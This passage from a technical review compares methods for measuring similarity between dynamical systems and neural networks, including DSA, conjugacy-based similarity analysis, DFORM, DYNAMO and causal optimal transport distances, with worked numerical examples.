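SGOT took 0.12 milliseconds per comparison, against 0.03 for eigenvalues alone and 4.96 for a direct comparison of the operators without alignment. SGOT's computation grows as $n^2r^2 + r^3\log r$ for $n$ samples and rank $r$. Germain and colleagues prove that the estimated distance converges to the true one, but even under their most favourable assumptions, the error bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

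The metric also provides a way to average systems. Averaging the matrices of two rotations, by 45 and 135 degrees per step, gives a system that rotates its state by 90 degrees per step but also shrinks it by 29%, although neither original system decays. Germain and colleagues found the same artificial damping when they averaged operators entry by entry. Averages under SGOT instead had frequencies and decay rates between those of the original systems.

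Sutavani and Vaidya (2026), in *A Data-Driven Koopman-Behavioral Distance for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compare systems without fitting an operator. They evaluate a dictionary of observables along a trajectory of each system, arrange each set of values in a Hankel matrix, and measure the angles between the leading subspaces of the two matrices. A smooth relabelling of states leaves the distance unchanged if the analyst relabels the observables to match. This requires knowing the relabelling, which analysts comparing two networks are usually trying to discover.

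### Aligning eigenfunctions

Glaz allows more general alignments than DSA does, while keeping an exact solution. If two systems are conjugate through an invertible matrix $T$ acting on observables, then $T$ must match both their operators and their trajectories. Glaz rewrites both conditions in terms of eigenfunctions:

$$\Lambda_f = C^{-1}\Lambda_g C, \qquad \Phi_g = C\Phi_f.$$

The diagonal matrices $\Lambda_f$ and $\Lambda_g$ contain the eigenvalues, and the rows of $\Phi_f$ and $\Phi_g$ contain the eigenfunctions' values over time. Glaz restricts $C$ to unitary matrices, the complex counterpart of rotations and reflections. The corresponding $T$ can still be a shear, because converting observables to eigenfunctions may stretch the space. The sheared matrices that DSA cannot align therefore have the same $\Lambda$ and match exactly.

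For systems that are not conjugate, the $C$ that best matches the eigenvalues may match the trajectories poorly, and vice versa. Glaz treats this as a trade-off between two extreme solutions, one that minimizes the eigenvalue error and one that minimizes the trajectory error. Both have exact formulas whose computation grows with the cube of the matrix size. Glaz combines the two solutions into a single score that also accounts for the compromises between them.

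Including trajectories requires the recordings to have corresponding time steps, because the equation $\Phi_g = C\Phi_f$ compares the systems column by column. DSA does not require this. The method also assumes that both operators are diagonalizable. Glaz tested it on a simple benchmark and on the engineering problem of comparing the dynamics of biological muscle with those of simplified artificial actuators.

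### What each method treats as the same

| Method | Two systems count as the same if | Recordings must share | Computation for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA | A rotation or reflection aligns their fitted matrices | Sampling rate | Non-convex search |
| Eigenvalue Wasserstein distance | Their fitted eigenvalues agree | Sampling rate, unless converted to rates per second | Exact matching |
| Martin's distance | Their linear models have the same dynamics, in any coordinates | Sampling rate | Formula |
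| KoopSTD | Their eigenvalues agree after the residual test | Sampling rate and window settings | Comparison of spectra |
| SGOT | Their eigenvalues and eigenspaces both agree | Channels | Exact matching |
| Glaz's pseudometrics | One unitary matrix aligns both eigenvalues and eigenfunctions | Time steps | Exact formulas |

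## Searching for the map between state spaces

The distances described so far come from aligning matrices or matching eigenvalues. Godara and colleagues object to DSA mainly because, they argue, orthogonal alignment is neither necessary nor sufficient for conjugacy. Two systems' matrices can align even when no relabelling of states maps one system onto the other, and such a relabelling can exist but fall outside the permitted alignments. They propose searching for the relabelling itself.

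### Conjugate systems that no rotation aligns

Take two variables that decay independently, and a second system that is a bent copy of the first:

$$x_1 \to 0.9x_1, \quad x_2 \to 0.5x_2; \qquad\qquad y_1 \to 0.9y_1, \quad y_2 \to 0.5y_2 + 0.31y_1^2.$$

The map $h(x_1,x_2) = (x_1,\, x_2 + x_1^2)$ is a smooth conjugacy from the first system to the second. Now describe the first system with the observables $x_1, x_2, x_1^2$ and the second with $y_1, y_2, y_1^2$. Both sets are closed, so the fitted matrices are exact:

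$$F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}, \quad G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.31 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.81 \end{pmatrix}, \quad P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

$P$ converts the first set of observables into the second. Its middle row, for example, gives $y_2 = x_2 + x_1^2$. $P$ satisfies $PF = GP$, the intertwining relation in matrix form. But $P$ is a shear, which is not orthogonal, and the best orthogonal alignment of $F$ and $G$ leaves a distance of 0.24.

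DSA normally whitens the data first, and whitening can repair this example. Let $\Sigma_x$ be the average of $zz^\top$ over the first recording, where $z$ is the vector of observables, and define $\Sigma_y$ in the same way for the second. If the second recording visits exactly the images under $h$ of the states in the first, then $\Sigma_y = P\Sigma_xP^\top$. In whitened coordinates, $P$ becomes $Q = \Sigma_y^{-1/2}P\,\Sigma_x^{1/2}$, and

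$$QQ^\top = \Sigma_y^{-1/2}\,P\Sigma_xP^\top\,\Sigma_y^{-1/2} = I.$$

So $Q$ is orthogonal, and the DSA distance is zero.

According to Godara and colleagues, a relabelling induces an orthogonal matrix only if it preserves the relevant measure, which here means how often a recording samples each region of the state space. In the other direction, *Score the Algebra, Not the Span* (2026) proves that composing functions with a one-to-one map is a unitary operation if the map has a well-behaved inverse and carries the measure on the first state space to the measure on the second.

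Long recordings of ongoing activity often meet this condition automatically, because the activity visits each part of an attractor with a characteristic frequency, and a smooth relabelling of the states preserves those frequencies. Recordings of activity that settles to rest meet it less reliably, because the states they sample depend on where the experimenter started the network. Noise can also break the correspondence. The sheared pair from the discussion of DSA still had a distance of 0.249 after whitening, because both systems received equal noise in every direction, whereas shearing such noise makes it stronger in some directions than in others.

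Even a perfect match between the measures does not guarantee a low score, because the result holds for all functions of the state at once and a fit keeps only a few. *Deep Learning of Conjugate Mappings* (2021) mentions a classic pair, the logistic map $x \to 4x(1-x)$ and the tent map, which doubles $y$ up to one half and then descends as $2-2y$. The relabelling

$$y = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{x}$$

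carries the first onto the second. The logistic states 0.25, 0.75, 0.75, for instance, become 1/3, 2/3, 2/3. A long logistic trajectory crowds towards 0 and 1, a long tent trajectory spreads evenly, and the relabelling accounts for the difference exactly. But $y$ is not a polynomial in $x$. If an analyst describes each system with the first few powers of its own variable, the two sets of functions do not correspond, and the fitted matrices need not align.

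### Operators that align without a conjugacy

Alignment can also mislead in the other direction, by matching systems that are not conjugate. If the one-variable system $x \to 0.5x$ is described with the observables $x$ and $x^2$, the fitted matrix is diagonal, with entries 0.5 and 0.25. The two-variable system $y_1 \to 0.5y_1$, $y_2 \to 0.25y_2$, described with its own two coordinates, has the same matrix, so the distance between the two systems is zero. No conjugacy exists, because one state space is a line and the other a plane.

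Godara and colleagues use a counterexample that holds even when the analyst knows the complete Koopman operators, so a small number of observables cannot explain it, as it might explain the previous result. They build it from Bernoulli shifts, which are idealized models of coin-tossing. A state is a row of symbols that extends endlessly in both directions, with each symbol chosen independently and with equal probability. The update rule moves the whole row one place to the left.

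Suppose there are two symbols, +1 and −1, and let $s_j$ be the symbol at position $j$. The products of symbols at finitely many different positions, such as $s_0$ or $s_0s_3$, together with the constant function, form an orthonormal basis for the square-integrable observables. The Koopman operator turns $s_0s_3$ into $s_1s_4$, and $s_1s_4$ into $s_2s_5$. The nonconstant basis functions therefore form countably many endless chains, and the operator moves each function one place along its chain.

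With three symbols, each position needs two nonconstant functions instead of one, so there are more ways to build a product. But every product still belongs to an endless chain, and there are still countably many chains. We can therefore pair each chain of the first system with a chain of the second and match the functions along them in order. This matching defines a unitary operator that carries one Koopman operator exactly onto the other.

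The systems are nevertheless different. A row that repeats every $n$ places is a state that returns after $n$ steps, and there are $2^n$ such rows with two symbols and $3^n$ with three. The two-symbol system therefore has two fixed points and the three-symbol system has three, but conjugacy would preserve the number. The unitary operator does not come from a relabelling, because it does not preserve products. The square of $s_0$ is constant, but the square of a corresponding function in the three-symbol system need not be.

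*A note on quasi-similarity of Koopman operators* (2009) recalls the general fact behind this example: all Bernoulli shifts are spectrally equivalent, and entropy distinguishes them. Entropy is the amount of new information per step, which is 1 bit for two equally likely symbols and 1.58 bits for three.

DSA would not detect the difference either. Suppose we record the symbol at one position, written as ±1 in the first system and as −1, 0 or 1 in the second, and use ten delays. In both systems, past symbols do not help predict the next one, so with enough data the regression predicts zero for the new entry and copies the other nine. The two fitted matrices are identical, and whitening does not change them.

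*On the history of the isomorphism problem of dynamical systems* (2011) traces this problem through the work of John von Neumann. In 1932 he proved that two ergodic systems whose operators have only discrete frequencies are equivalent exactly when they have the same eigenvalues. Equivalent here means that the states of one system can be matched to those of the other in a way that preserves probabilities, though the matching need not be continuous. In a 1941 letter to Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann showed that this result fails when part of the spectrum is continuous. The Bernoulli example is therefore most worrying for chaotic or very irregular activity. For a network that runs on a limit cycle, the complete spectrum is informative, and a false match is more likely to come from a fit that keeps too few observables, as with the line and the plane.

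### Conjugacy-based similarity analysis

Godara and colleagues' alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis (CSA), keeps the fitted operators and changes only the alignments. Let $\psi$ be the vector of observables for the first system and $\chi$ the vector for the second. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a matrix $F$ that advances $\psi$ by one step, and a matrix $G$ that advances $\chi$.
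2. Choose a family of candidate maps $h$ from the first state space to the second.
3. For each candidate, find the matrix $P$ that best predicts $\chi(h(x))$ from $\psi(x)$ over the sampled states.
4. Compute the score below, and keep the candidate with the lowest value.

$$\frac{\|PF - GP\|_F}{\|P\|_F}$$

The numerator compares two routes from the first system's current observables to the second system's next ones. $PF$ advances the first system one step and then maps the result to the second system's observables, while $GP$ does the mapping before the step. If $h$ is a conjugacy and the observables are rich enough, both routes give the same result. When $P$ is orthogonal, the score equals the difference that DSA would measure with the same alignment, divided by the square root of the rank, so the two methods can be put on the same scale.

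In the bent example, suppose that the family is $h_c(x_1,x_2) = (x_1,\, x_2 + cx_1^2)$. The 1 in the upper right part of $P$ becomes $c$, and the score works out to

$$\frac{0.31\,|c-1|}{\sqrt{3+c^2}}.$$

It is 0.18 at $c=0$, zero at $c=1$, where the candidate is the true conjugacy, and 0.12 at $c=2$. DSA's distance without whitening, put on the same scale, is 0.14.

Dividing by the size of $P$ prevents a search from succeeding merely by shrinking $P$ towards zero, but other degenerate solutions remain. If the observables include a constant, a map that sends all states to a fixed point of the second system satisfies the equation perfectly, so the candidates have to be one-to-one. Extreme stretching can also make the score misleadingly low. The matrices $D$ and $J$ from the discussion of DSA have equal eigenvalues but are not linearly conjugate, yet stretching one axis a hundredfold brings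 their score down to 0.01.

The observables also limit which conjugacies the score can detect. If the only observable for each of the earlier contractions, with slopes 0.5 and 0.8, is its own coordinate, then $P$ is a single number and cancels, so the score is 0.3 for every candidate. Even the power law that makes the two systems topologically conjugate scores 0.3, because no multiple of $x$ resembles it near zero.

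### Tests of CSA

In one test, Godara and colleagues compared logistic maps whose operators they had fitted with two different dictionaries. The analyst chooses the dictionary, so a good measure should be insensitive to it. CSA's distances had a correlation of 0.977 with the reference distances and DSA's had one of 0.671, so CSA accounted for about 95% of the variation in the reference and DSA for about 45%.

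A small calculation shows why the dictionary matters to DSA. Describe $x \to 0.5x$ once with $x$ and $x^2$, and once with $x$ and $x + x^2$. The matrices are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Orthogonal alignment leaves a distance of 0.19 between a system and itself. CSA gives zero because, when $h$ is the identity map, $P$ is the conversion between dictionaries. Whitening both dictionaries on the same states would also give zero, since every function in one dictionary is a weighted sum of functions in the other. Whitening would not help if each dictionary contained functions that the other lacked.

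The other main test, the experiment with smoothly warped copies of contractions, used delay coordinates, as DSA usually does. DSA's scaled distance rose to between 0.5 and 0.8, while CSA's score stayed at or below about 0.08. Both methods used the same fitted operators, so the difference comes from the alignments each method permits.

Godara and colleagues admit that both tests gave CSA an advantage, because they supplied it with a family of maps that contained the true one. DSA received no such information. The experiments show that the conjugacy can be recovered from the fitted operators, but not that an analyst could find one between a recording of motor cortex and a trained network, where nobody knows what kind of map to look for.

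Conjugate systems can look different if the family of candidate maps omits the true map. The systems in the bent example are smoothly conjugate, but if the candidates are $h(x_1,x_2) = (x_1,\, x_2 + cx_1)$, the best score is 0.18, at $c=0$. From this score alone, an analyst could not tell whether the family lacks the true map or the systems really differ. A larger family is less likely to omit the true map, but it is harder to search and may contain more maps that score well by distorting the space.

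Eigenfunctions can be used to construct the map without guessing a family of maps. *On Matching, and Even Rectifying, Dynamical Systems through Koopman Operator Eigenfunctions* (2017) pairs eigenfunctions of the two systems that have the same eigenvalue, then solves for the relabelling. In the bent example, the first system has eigenfunctions $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second has $y_1$ and $y_2 - y_1^2$, both with eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. Setting $y_1 = x_1$ and $y_2 - y_1^2 = x_2$ gives $y_2 = x_2 + x_1^2$, which is $h$. Multiplying either eigenfunction by a nonzero constant gives another valid conjugacy, so the map is not unique. The construction works only if the analyst can estimate enough eigenfunctions to tell states apart, which is hard in the cases where Koopman fits fail.

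*Deep Learning of Conjugate Mappings* learns the map with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The encoder relabels the states, and the decoder inverts the relabelling. Training also finds a simple polynomial rule for the relabelled states, and one term of the loss penalizes violations of conjugacy. The method is meant to simplify one system rather than compare two, but it shows that a family of candidate maps can be flexible enough that little needs to be known about the map in advance.

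### DSA as a descriptive score

The objection rules out using DSA to validate models of the brain. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* proposes this use on the grounds that DSA yields a high similarity score if a network implements the same computational mechanism as motor cortex. But the warped contractions score badly even though they are topologically conjugate, the property *Beyond Geometry* used to motivate DSA. Systems with different fixed points can also have identical operators, so a high score does not establish a shared mechanism.

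The scores may still be informative. Godara and colleagues accept that orthogonal similarity may reveal useful structure, as long as nobody takes it as proof of shared dynamics. DSA needs no family of maps, gives a true metric on the fitted matrices when the alignment is exact, and has some empirical support as a graded score. In Guilhot and colleagues' experiment on compositional tasks, it was the only measure that ordered trained networks as expected, although they did not include any method that searches for a map and used no neural data.

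*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) is closer to this descriptive use. The researchers trained recurrent networks without any constraint that favoured oscillation, and some networks developed phase codes, which represent information by the timing of an oscillation. They computed the DSA distance between every pair of networks and drew a two-dimensional map in which similar networks lie close together. Such a map can suggest which networks to examine more closely, and it would still be useful if some distances partly reflected the fit. However, the researchers said they chose DSA because it assesses topological structure while ignoring differences in geometry, which is a stronger claim. The warped contractions show that DSA does not reliably do this.

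Comparisons are most trustworthy when the networks do the same task, the recordings cover corresponding states, and the analyst uses the same settings for every pair. The measures can then match, and fitting errors may affect all pairs similarly. A score for a single pair, such as one model and one brain area, isn't protected from fitting errors in this way.

### Learning a map between vector fields

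DFORM, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2024, works directly on the models' equations instead of using linear operators. It trains an invertible neural network $\varphi$ to map one model's vector field onto another's. The goal is smooth orbital equivalence, which ignores differences in speed along corresponding paths.

Let the systems be $\dot x = f(x)$ and $\dot y = g(y)$. The map turns each velocity $f(x)$ into $J_\varphi(x)\,f(x)$, and these transformed velocities make up the pushforward of $f$, written $\varphi_*f$. Training tries to make them point in the same direction as $g$ at every sampled state. Chen and colleagues call the quantity to be minimized the orbital similarity loss and relate it to the cosine similarity between $\varphi_*f$ and $g$. The relation is easy to see if we reduce both velocities at a point to length 1 and square their difference:

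$$\left\| \frac{\varphi_*f}{\|\varphi_*f\|} - \frac{g}{\|g\|} \right\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The mismatch is 0 for parallel velocities, 2 for perpendicular ones and 4 for opposite ones.

For example, let $f(x_1,x_2) = (-x_2,\, x_1)$, which moves the state around circles, and $g(y_1,y_2) = (-4y_2,\, y_1)$, which moves it around ellipses twice as fast. Without relabelling, the velocities at the point (1, 1) are (−1, 1) and (−4, 1), and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.86. If $\varphi$ doubles the first coordinate, the pushforward at $(y_1,y_2)$ is $(-2y_2,\, y_1/2)$, which is half of $g$, so the cosine is 1 everywhere. DSA would distinguish these oscillators because their frequencies differ.

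As discussed earlier, ignoring speed is useful for comparing slow and fast movements but not for studying memory. Direction also carries little information where the activity hardly changes. Along a line attractor, for example, the velocity is nearly zero, and a tiny change in the weights can reverse its direction.

Because $\varphi$ is invertible, DFORM can evaluate the alignment forward, by comparing $\varphi_*f$ with $g$, and backward, by comparing $f$ with $(\varphi^{-1})_*g$. The two results can differ if the map squeezes one system into a small part of the other, the problem described earlier.

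Training does not always find the best map. In Chen and colleagues' tests on recurrent networks, for example, it left fixed points misplaced. A low similarity score can therefore result from a failed search. Similarly, DSA's score, which is a distance, can be too high when its solver stops early.

Unlike a distance, the learned map can help find limit cycles. If the position of a limit cycle in one model is known, its image under $\varphi$ is a candidate for a cycle in the other model, which an analyst can check by computing velocities there. This is most useful for saddle cycles, which repel the state in some directions, so a simulation almost never settles on one. In the 2025 extension, Chen and colleagues used DFORM to locate such cycles on low-dimensional surfaces inside high-dimensional models. They also applied it to recurrent networks fitted to human fMRI recordings, where it found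 limit cycles in good agreement with an earlier numerical analysis.

The fMRI case also shows that DFORM needs the velocity at every state its search reaches, including states the recording never visited. A trained network's equations give this velocity directly, but for a brain the researcher must first fit a model to the recording and then compare models. Any error in the fitted model, especially in regions with little data, affects the comparison. DSA needs only the recordings. It fits a linear model to each one, which is a much smaller problem. CSA falls between the two because it uses recorded states, as DSA does, but also needs a family of maps to apply to them.

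### One model for a whole population

DSA, CSA and DFORM all compare two systems at a time. Cotler and colleagues place an entire population of networks in one space. Their algorithm, DYNAMO, trains the meta-model mentioned earlier to emulate any network in the population. The meta-model receives the usual input $u$ and a short vector $\theta$ that determines which network it emulates. Each network $n$ has its own vector $\theta_n$, which is its position in the new space.

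The loss enforces two requirements. When the meta-model receives $\theta_n$, its outputs must be close to those of network $n$. Its hidden states must also evolve in the same way, after a learned map $V_n$ converts them into the hidden states of that network:

$$V_n\big(\tilde F(\theta_n, u, s)\big) \approx F_n\big(u, V_n(s)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the meta-model's hidden state, $\tilde F$ is its update rule and $F_n$ is the rule of network $n$. This is the conjugacy equation with inputs, except that $V_n$ need not be invertible. Training adjusts the meta-model, the maps and the vectors together.

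For example, suppose a population has two one-variable networks, $x \to 0.5x + u$ and $x \to 0.8x + u$, and the meta-model is $s \to \theta s + u$. With $V_n$ as the identity, setting $\theta$ to 0.5 reproduces the first network exactly, and setting it to 0.8 reproduces the second. A third network, $x \to 0.5x + 2u$, is the first with its state measured in different units. The map $V(s) = 2s$ converts the units, so the third network's hidden dynamics get the same $\theta$ as the first's. If its output also compensates for the units, the first and third networks occupy the same point.

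Intermediate points can also be meaningful. In this example, $\theta = 0.65$ gives a working network whose memory fades at a rate between those of the first two. Cotler and colleagues averaged the vectors of several trained networks and got a network that performed the task about as well. Averaging the connection strengths would normally fail, because the neurons of separately trained networks do not correspond. Cotler and colleagues also used the space to group networks by how they compute, and found the grouping less sensitive to arbitrary changes in how a network is written down.

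Distances in this space have no fixed unit. A meta-model that multiplied its state by $\theta^3$ would emulate the population equally well, but the first two networks would then be at 0.79 and 0.93, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.30 to 0.13. Positions can also change when the analyst adds networks or repeats the training. Networks at the same point are good candidates for a shared mechanism, but a distance of 0.3 in one embedding is not comparable to 0.3 in another.

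Training the meta-model requires each network's outputs and hidden states for known inputs, which is more access than DSA needs. But to compare 2,880 networks, DYNAMO trains only one meta-model and 2,880 maps, while DFORM would have to train a separate map for each of more than four million pairs.

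## Comparing noisy trajectories with optimal transport

The matched decision circuits showed that averaging over trials removes fluctuations that contain evidence about the dynamics. Optimal transport, the optimization problem that defines the Wasserstein distance, can be used to compare whole sets of noisy trajectories instead of their averages.

### How fluctuations reveal dynamics

The one-variable versions of those circuits multiply any chance deviation from the average by $a$ at every step. After ten steps, the leaky circuit ($a = 0.9$) retains 35% of a random push, and the line attractor ($a = 1$) retains all of it. Fluctuations at two times $s \le t$ therefore have the covariance

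$$\operatorname{Cov}(x(s), x(t)) = a^{t-s}\operatorname{Var}(x(s)).$$

The input does not appear in this formula, so it cannot hide a difference in $a$.

Large networks behave in a similar way. Khona and Fiete explain that a point attractor continually erases noise, while a continuous attractor erases only the part that points away from it. If each of 1,000 neurons receives independent noise, only about 3% of the noise amplitude lies along a line attractor. That part accumulates, and its variance grows in proportion to time. On a limit cycle, the uncorrected noise shifts the timing, so the standard deviation of when the network reaches a given state grows as the square root of time.

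### Stochastic shape distances

*Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks* extends Procrustes distance to noisy responses. Let $m_x(t)$ be the mean activity of network $x$ at time $t$ over many trials, and let $P_x(t)$ be the covariance matrix of its neurons at that time. The stochastic shape distance is

$$d^2 = \min_{Q \in O(N)} \sum_t \Big[(2-\alpha)\,\|m_x(t) - Qm_y(t)\|^2 + \alpha\, B^2\big(P_x(t),\, QP_y(t)Q^\top\big)\Big].$$

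A single orthogonal matrix $Q$ aligns the two networks at all times. $B$ is the Bures distance between covariance matrices, which for a single neuron is the difference between the two standard deviations. The analyst chooses $\alpha$ between 0 and 2. At $\alpha = 0$ only the means count, which gives Procrustes distance, and at $\alpha = 2$ only the covariances count. At $\alpha = 1$, if the responses are Gaussian, $d^2$ is the sum over time of the squared Wasserstein distances between the two networks' distributions of activity.

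The method was designed for static stimuli, with one distribution of responses per stimulus. In that setting, the noise in biological responses resembled that of untrained deep networks for oriented gratings and that of trained ones for natural scenes. To apply the method to a recording that unfolds over time, an analyst can treat each time step as a separate stimulus.

Lipshutz, Nejatbakhsh and Williams (2024), in *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry*, did this in two examples and separated recurrent from external contributions to noisy activity, although the distance has no explicit notion of time. For a linear network with recurrent matrix $A$ and noise covariance $S$, the reason is that

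$$P(t) = A\,P(t-1)\,A^\top + S.$$

The covariance depends on the recurrent connections but not on the input, which is why the matched one-variable circuits had different variances.

### Why separate time slices are not enough

The formula for $P(t)$ also contains $S$, so a difference in noise can cancel a difference in $A$. In the one-variable circuits, we can choose the noise at each step so that the variance is exactly $t$ at step $t$, whatever the value of $a$:

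| Circuit | $a$ | Noise variance at steps 1 to 5 | Variance at step 5 | Correlation between steps 1 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 0.9 | 1, 1.19, 1.38, 1.57, 1.76 | 5 | 0.29 |
| Line attractor | 1.0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 0.45 |
| Unstable | 1.1 | 1, 0.79, 0.58, 0.37, 0.16 | 5 | 0.65 |

(Matching the unstable circuit for a sixth step is impossible because it would require a negative noise variance.) If the inputs also equalize the means, the circuits differ only in their correlations between times, and the stochastic shape distance between any two of them is zero for every $\alpha$.

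Nejatbakhsh and colleagues built a larger version of this problem from the three decision models of Galgali and colleagues, tuning the noise as well as the input so that all three systems had the same means and covariances at each time. Neither Procrustes distance nor the stochastic shape distance could distinguish them.

### Transport that cannot use the future

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues therefore propose the causal optimal transport distance, which compares entire processes. It pairs random trajectories of one network with random trajectories of the other and measures the average squared difference within pairs. A rule for forming the pairs is called a coupling, and the distance comes from the permitted coupling that makes this average smallest.

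Ordinary optimal transport treats each trajectory as one long list of numbers, so it can pair trajectories by how they end. A causal coupling has to build each pair step by step. Gunasingam and Wong (2024), in *Adapted optimal transport between Gaussian processes in discrete time*, state the condition as

$$\mathbb{P}(Y_{1:t} \in B \mid X_{1:T}) = \mathbb{P}(Y_{1:t} \in B \mid X_{1:t}),$$

where $X_{1:t}$ is the first trajectory up to time $t$ and $B$ is any set of possible histories. Once the past of $X$ is known, its future gives no further information about the past of $Y$. The same must hold with $X$ and $Y$ exchanged, which makes the coupling bicausal. Mathematicians also call this adapted optimal transport.

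For Gaussian processes the problem reduces to matrix alignment. Let $C_x$ be the covariance matrix of all the activity at all times, which has $NT$ rows for $N$ neurons and $T$ steps. Its Cholesky factor is a lower triangular matrix $L_x$ with $C_x = L_xL_x^\top$. Every trajectory can then be written as

$$x = m_x + L_x w,$$

where $w$ is independent noise of unit variance. The columns of $L_x$ that belong to step $t$ describe how a push at that step affects the activity then and later. The distance compares these responses:

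$$d^2 = \min_{Q,\,R_1,\dots,R_T} \Big[(2-\alpha)\sum_t \|m_x(t) - Qm_y(t)\|^2 + \alpha\,\|L_x - \bar{Q}L_y\bar{R}\|_F^2\Big].$$

The matrix $\bar{Q}$ applies the same rotation or reflection $Q$ to the neurons at every step, and $\bar{R}$ applies a separate one, $R_t$, to the noise at each step. Rotating the noise is harmless because it leaves the distribution of $w$ unchanged. Ordinary transport also allows rotations that mix noise from different steps, so its distance is never larger than this one. If activity at different times is uncorrelated in both networks, the formula reduces to the stochastic shape distance.

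Nejatbakhsh and colleagues compute the distance by alternating minimization. They use singular value decompositions to find the best $R_t$ for a fixed $Q$, then one more to find the best $Q$ for those $R_t$. Each step is exact, but the alternation can still stop at a local minimum.

### An example with equal variances

Let two neurons have mean zero and variance 1 at both of two time steps. The activity of neuron $x$ persists, with a correlation of 0.8 between the steps, and the activity of neuron $y$ at the second step is unrelated to the first. Their Cholesky factors are

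$$L_x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L_y = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With one neuron, each $R_t$ is 1 or −1, and the best choice here is 1, which leaves the noise unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$, the squared distance is $0.8^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.8$. The first term comes from $x$ retaining 80% of its first push, and the second from $x$ needing less fresh noise to keep its variance at 1. Ordinary transport on whole trajectories gives a squared distance of 0.42, and comparing each time slice separately gives zero. If both processes continue this way for $T$ steps, the squared causal distance is $0.8(T-1)$, while the slice-by-slice distance stays at zero.

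The same calculation separates the three circuits in the table. Over five steps, the distance is 0.72 between the leaky circuit and the line attractor, 1.07 between the unstable circuit and the line attractor, and 1.77 between the leaky and unstable circuits.

Two processes can sometimes be matched more closely by reversing the sign of the noise in one of them at some steps. In an example from Gunasingam and Wong, one process has $X_2 = 2X_1 + \varepsilon$ and the other has $Y_2 = -2Y_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise and both first steps have unit variance. If both processes receive identical noise, the mean squared difference between their trajectories is 16. Reversing the first step's noise in one process creates a mean squared difference of 4 at that step but removes the difference at the second, so the squared causal distance is 4. Ordinary transport reduces it only a little further,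 to 3.06.

### Ramping and sudden activity

Nejatbakhsh and colleagues use another pair of neurons to show what the causal constraint adds to ordinary transport. The first neuron's activity is random at step 1, with a small standard deviation $\epsilon$, and ramps up at step 2 to the same number multiplied by $\sigma/\epsilon$. The second neuron is silent at step 1 and jumps at step 2 to a random value with standard deviation $\sigma$. Both neurons end with the same distribution, but an observer can predict only the first neuron's final activity from its activity at step 1.

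Procrustes distance is zero for this pair, and both the stochastic shape distance and the ordinary Wasserstein distance equal $\epsilon$. Ordinary transport matches trajectories with the same endpoint, but a causal coupling cannot, because the first neuron's endpoint is fixed while the second's is still undetermined. The endpoints are therefore independent, which adds $2\sigma^2$ to the squared distance and makes the causal distance $\sqrt{\epsilon^2 + 2\sigma^2}$. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues print $\sqrt{\epsilon^2 + \sigma^2}$, which does not agree with their general formula. For the values they plot, $\sigma = 1.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, the causal distance is 2.18 and the other two nonzero distances are 0.5.

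This sensitivity is a drawback when the early signal is weak. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the two covariance matrices differ by at most 0.01 in any entry, yet the distance is 1.41. Adding independent measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both neurons masks the early signal and reduces the distance to 0.10.

### Comparison with DSA

The causal distance separated the three systems with tuned inputs and noise. DSA also separated them when Nejatbakhsh and colleagues chose the number of delays and the rank well, but it could fail with other settings. The causal distance has the advantage of needing neither setting, although the analyst still has to choose $\alpha$. DSA's regression does use relations between successive times, and in the two-step example a fit with one delay would give 0.8 for $x$ and 0 for $y$, so the test does not show that DSA lacks the information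 needed to separate the systems.

The two methods differ more clearly when circuits differ only in noise level, which DSA does not distinguish. Suppose two circuits follow $x \to 0.8x$ plus noise, with the noise twice as strong in the second. Both fits give 0.8, so the DSA distance is zero. If the first circuit has a steady variance of 1, the causal distance over ten steps is $\sqrt{10}$, or 3.16. The better choice depends on whether the researcher wants to compare the update rules or the reliability of the activity they produce.

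The causal distance uses only means and covariances, which describe a Gaussian process completely but can miss nonlinear dynamics. Gunasingam and Wong (2026), in *Adapted Optimal Transport between Filtered Gaussian Processes*, consider a process whose first value $X_1$ is standard Gaussian and whose second is $X_2 = (X_1^2 - 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The first value determines the second, but the two are uncorrelated, and both have mean zero and variance 1. The score of Nejatbakhsh and colleagues therefore cannot distinguish this process from independent noise.

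The Gaussian formula can exceed the true causal distance between non-Gaussian processes, whereas for ordinary transport it is a lower bound. Gunasingam and Wong construct a pair of processes for which the formula gives a squared distance of 9, but the true squared distance is at most 7.

### Data requirements and invariances

Estimating a covariance across time requires repeated trials with a common starting point and the same number of steps. If an animal reacts sooner on some trials than on others, the shifts in timing add to the covariance and can look like noise in the circuit. DSA does not have these requirements.

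The number of quantities to estimate grows quickly with the number of neurons and time steps. For 20 neurons and 50 time steps, $C_x$ has 1,000 rows and about 500,000 distinct entries. An estimate from 200 trials has a rank of at most 199, so it is singular and can have several Cholesky factors. Gunasingam and Wong show that these factors correspond to different assumptions about when information becomes available, and that two factors of the same covariance matrix can be a positive distance apart. Nejatbakhsh and colleagues adopt a convention that selects one factor, but an analyst would usually still have to reduce the number of neurons or time steps to get a reliable estimate.

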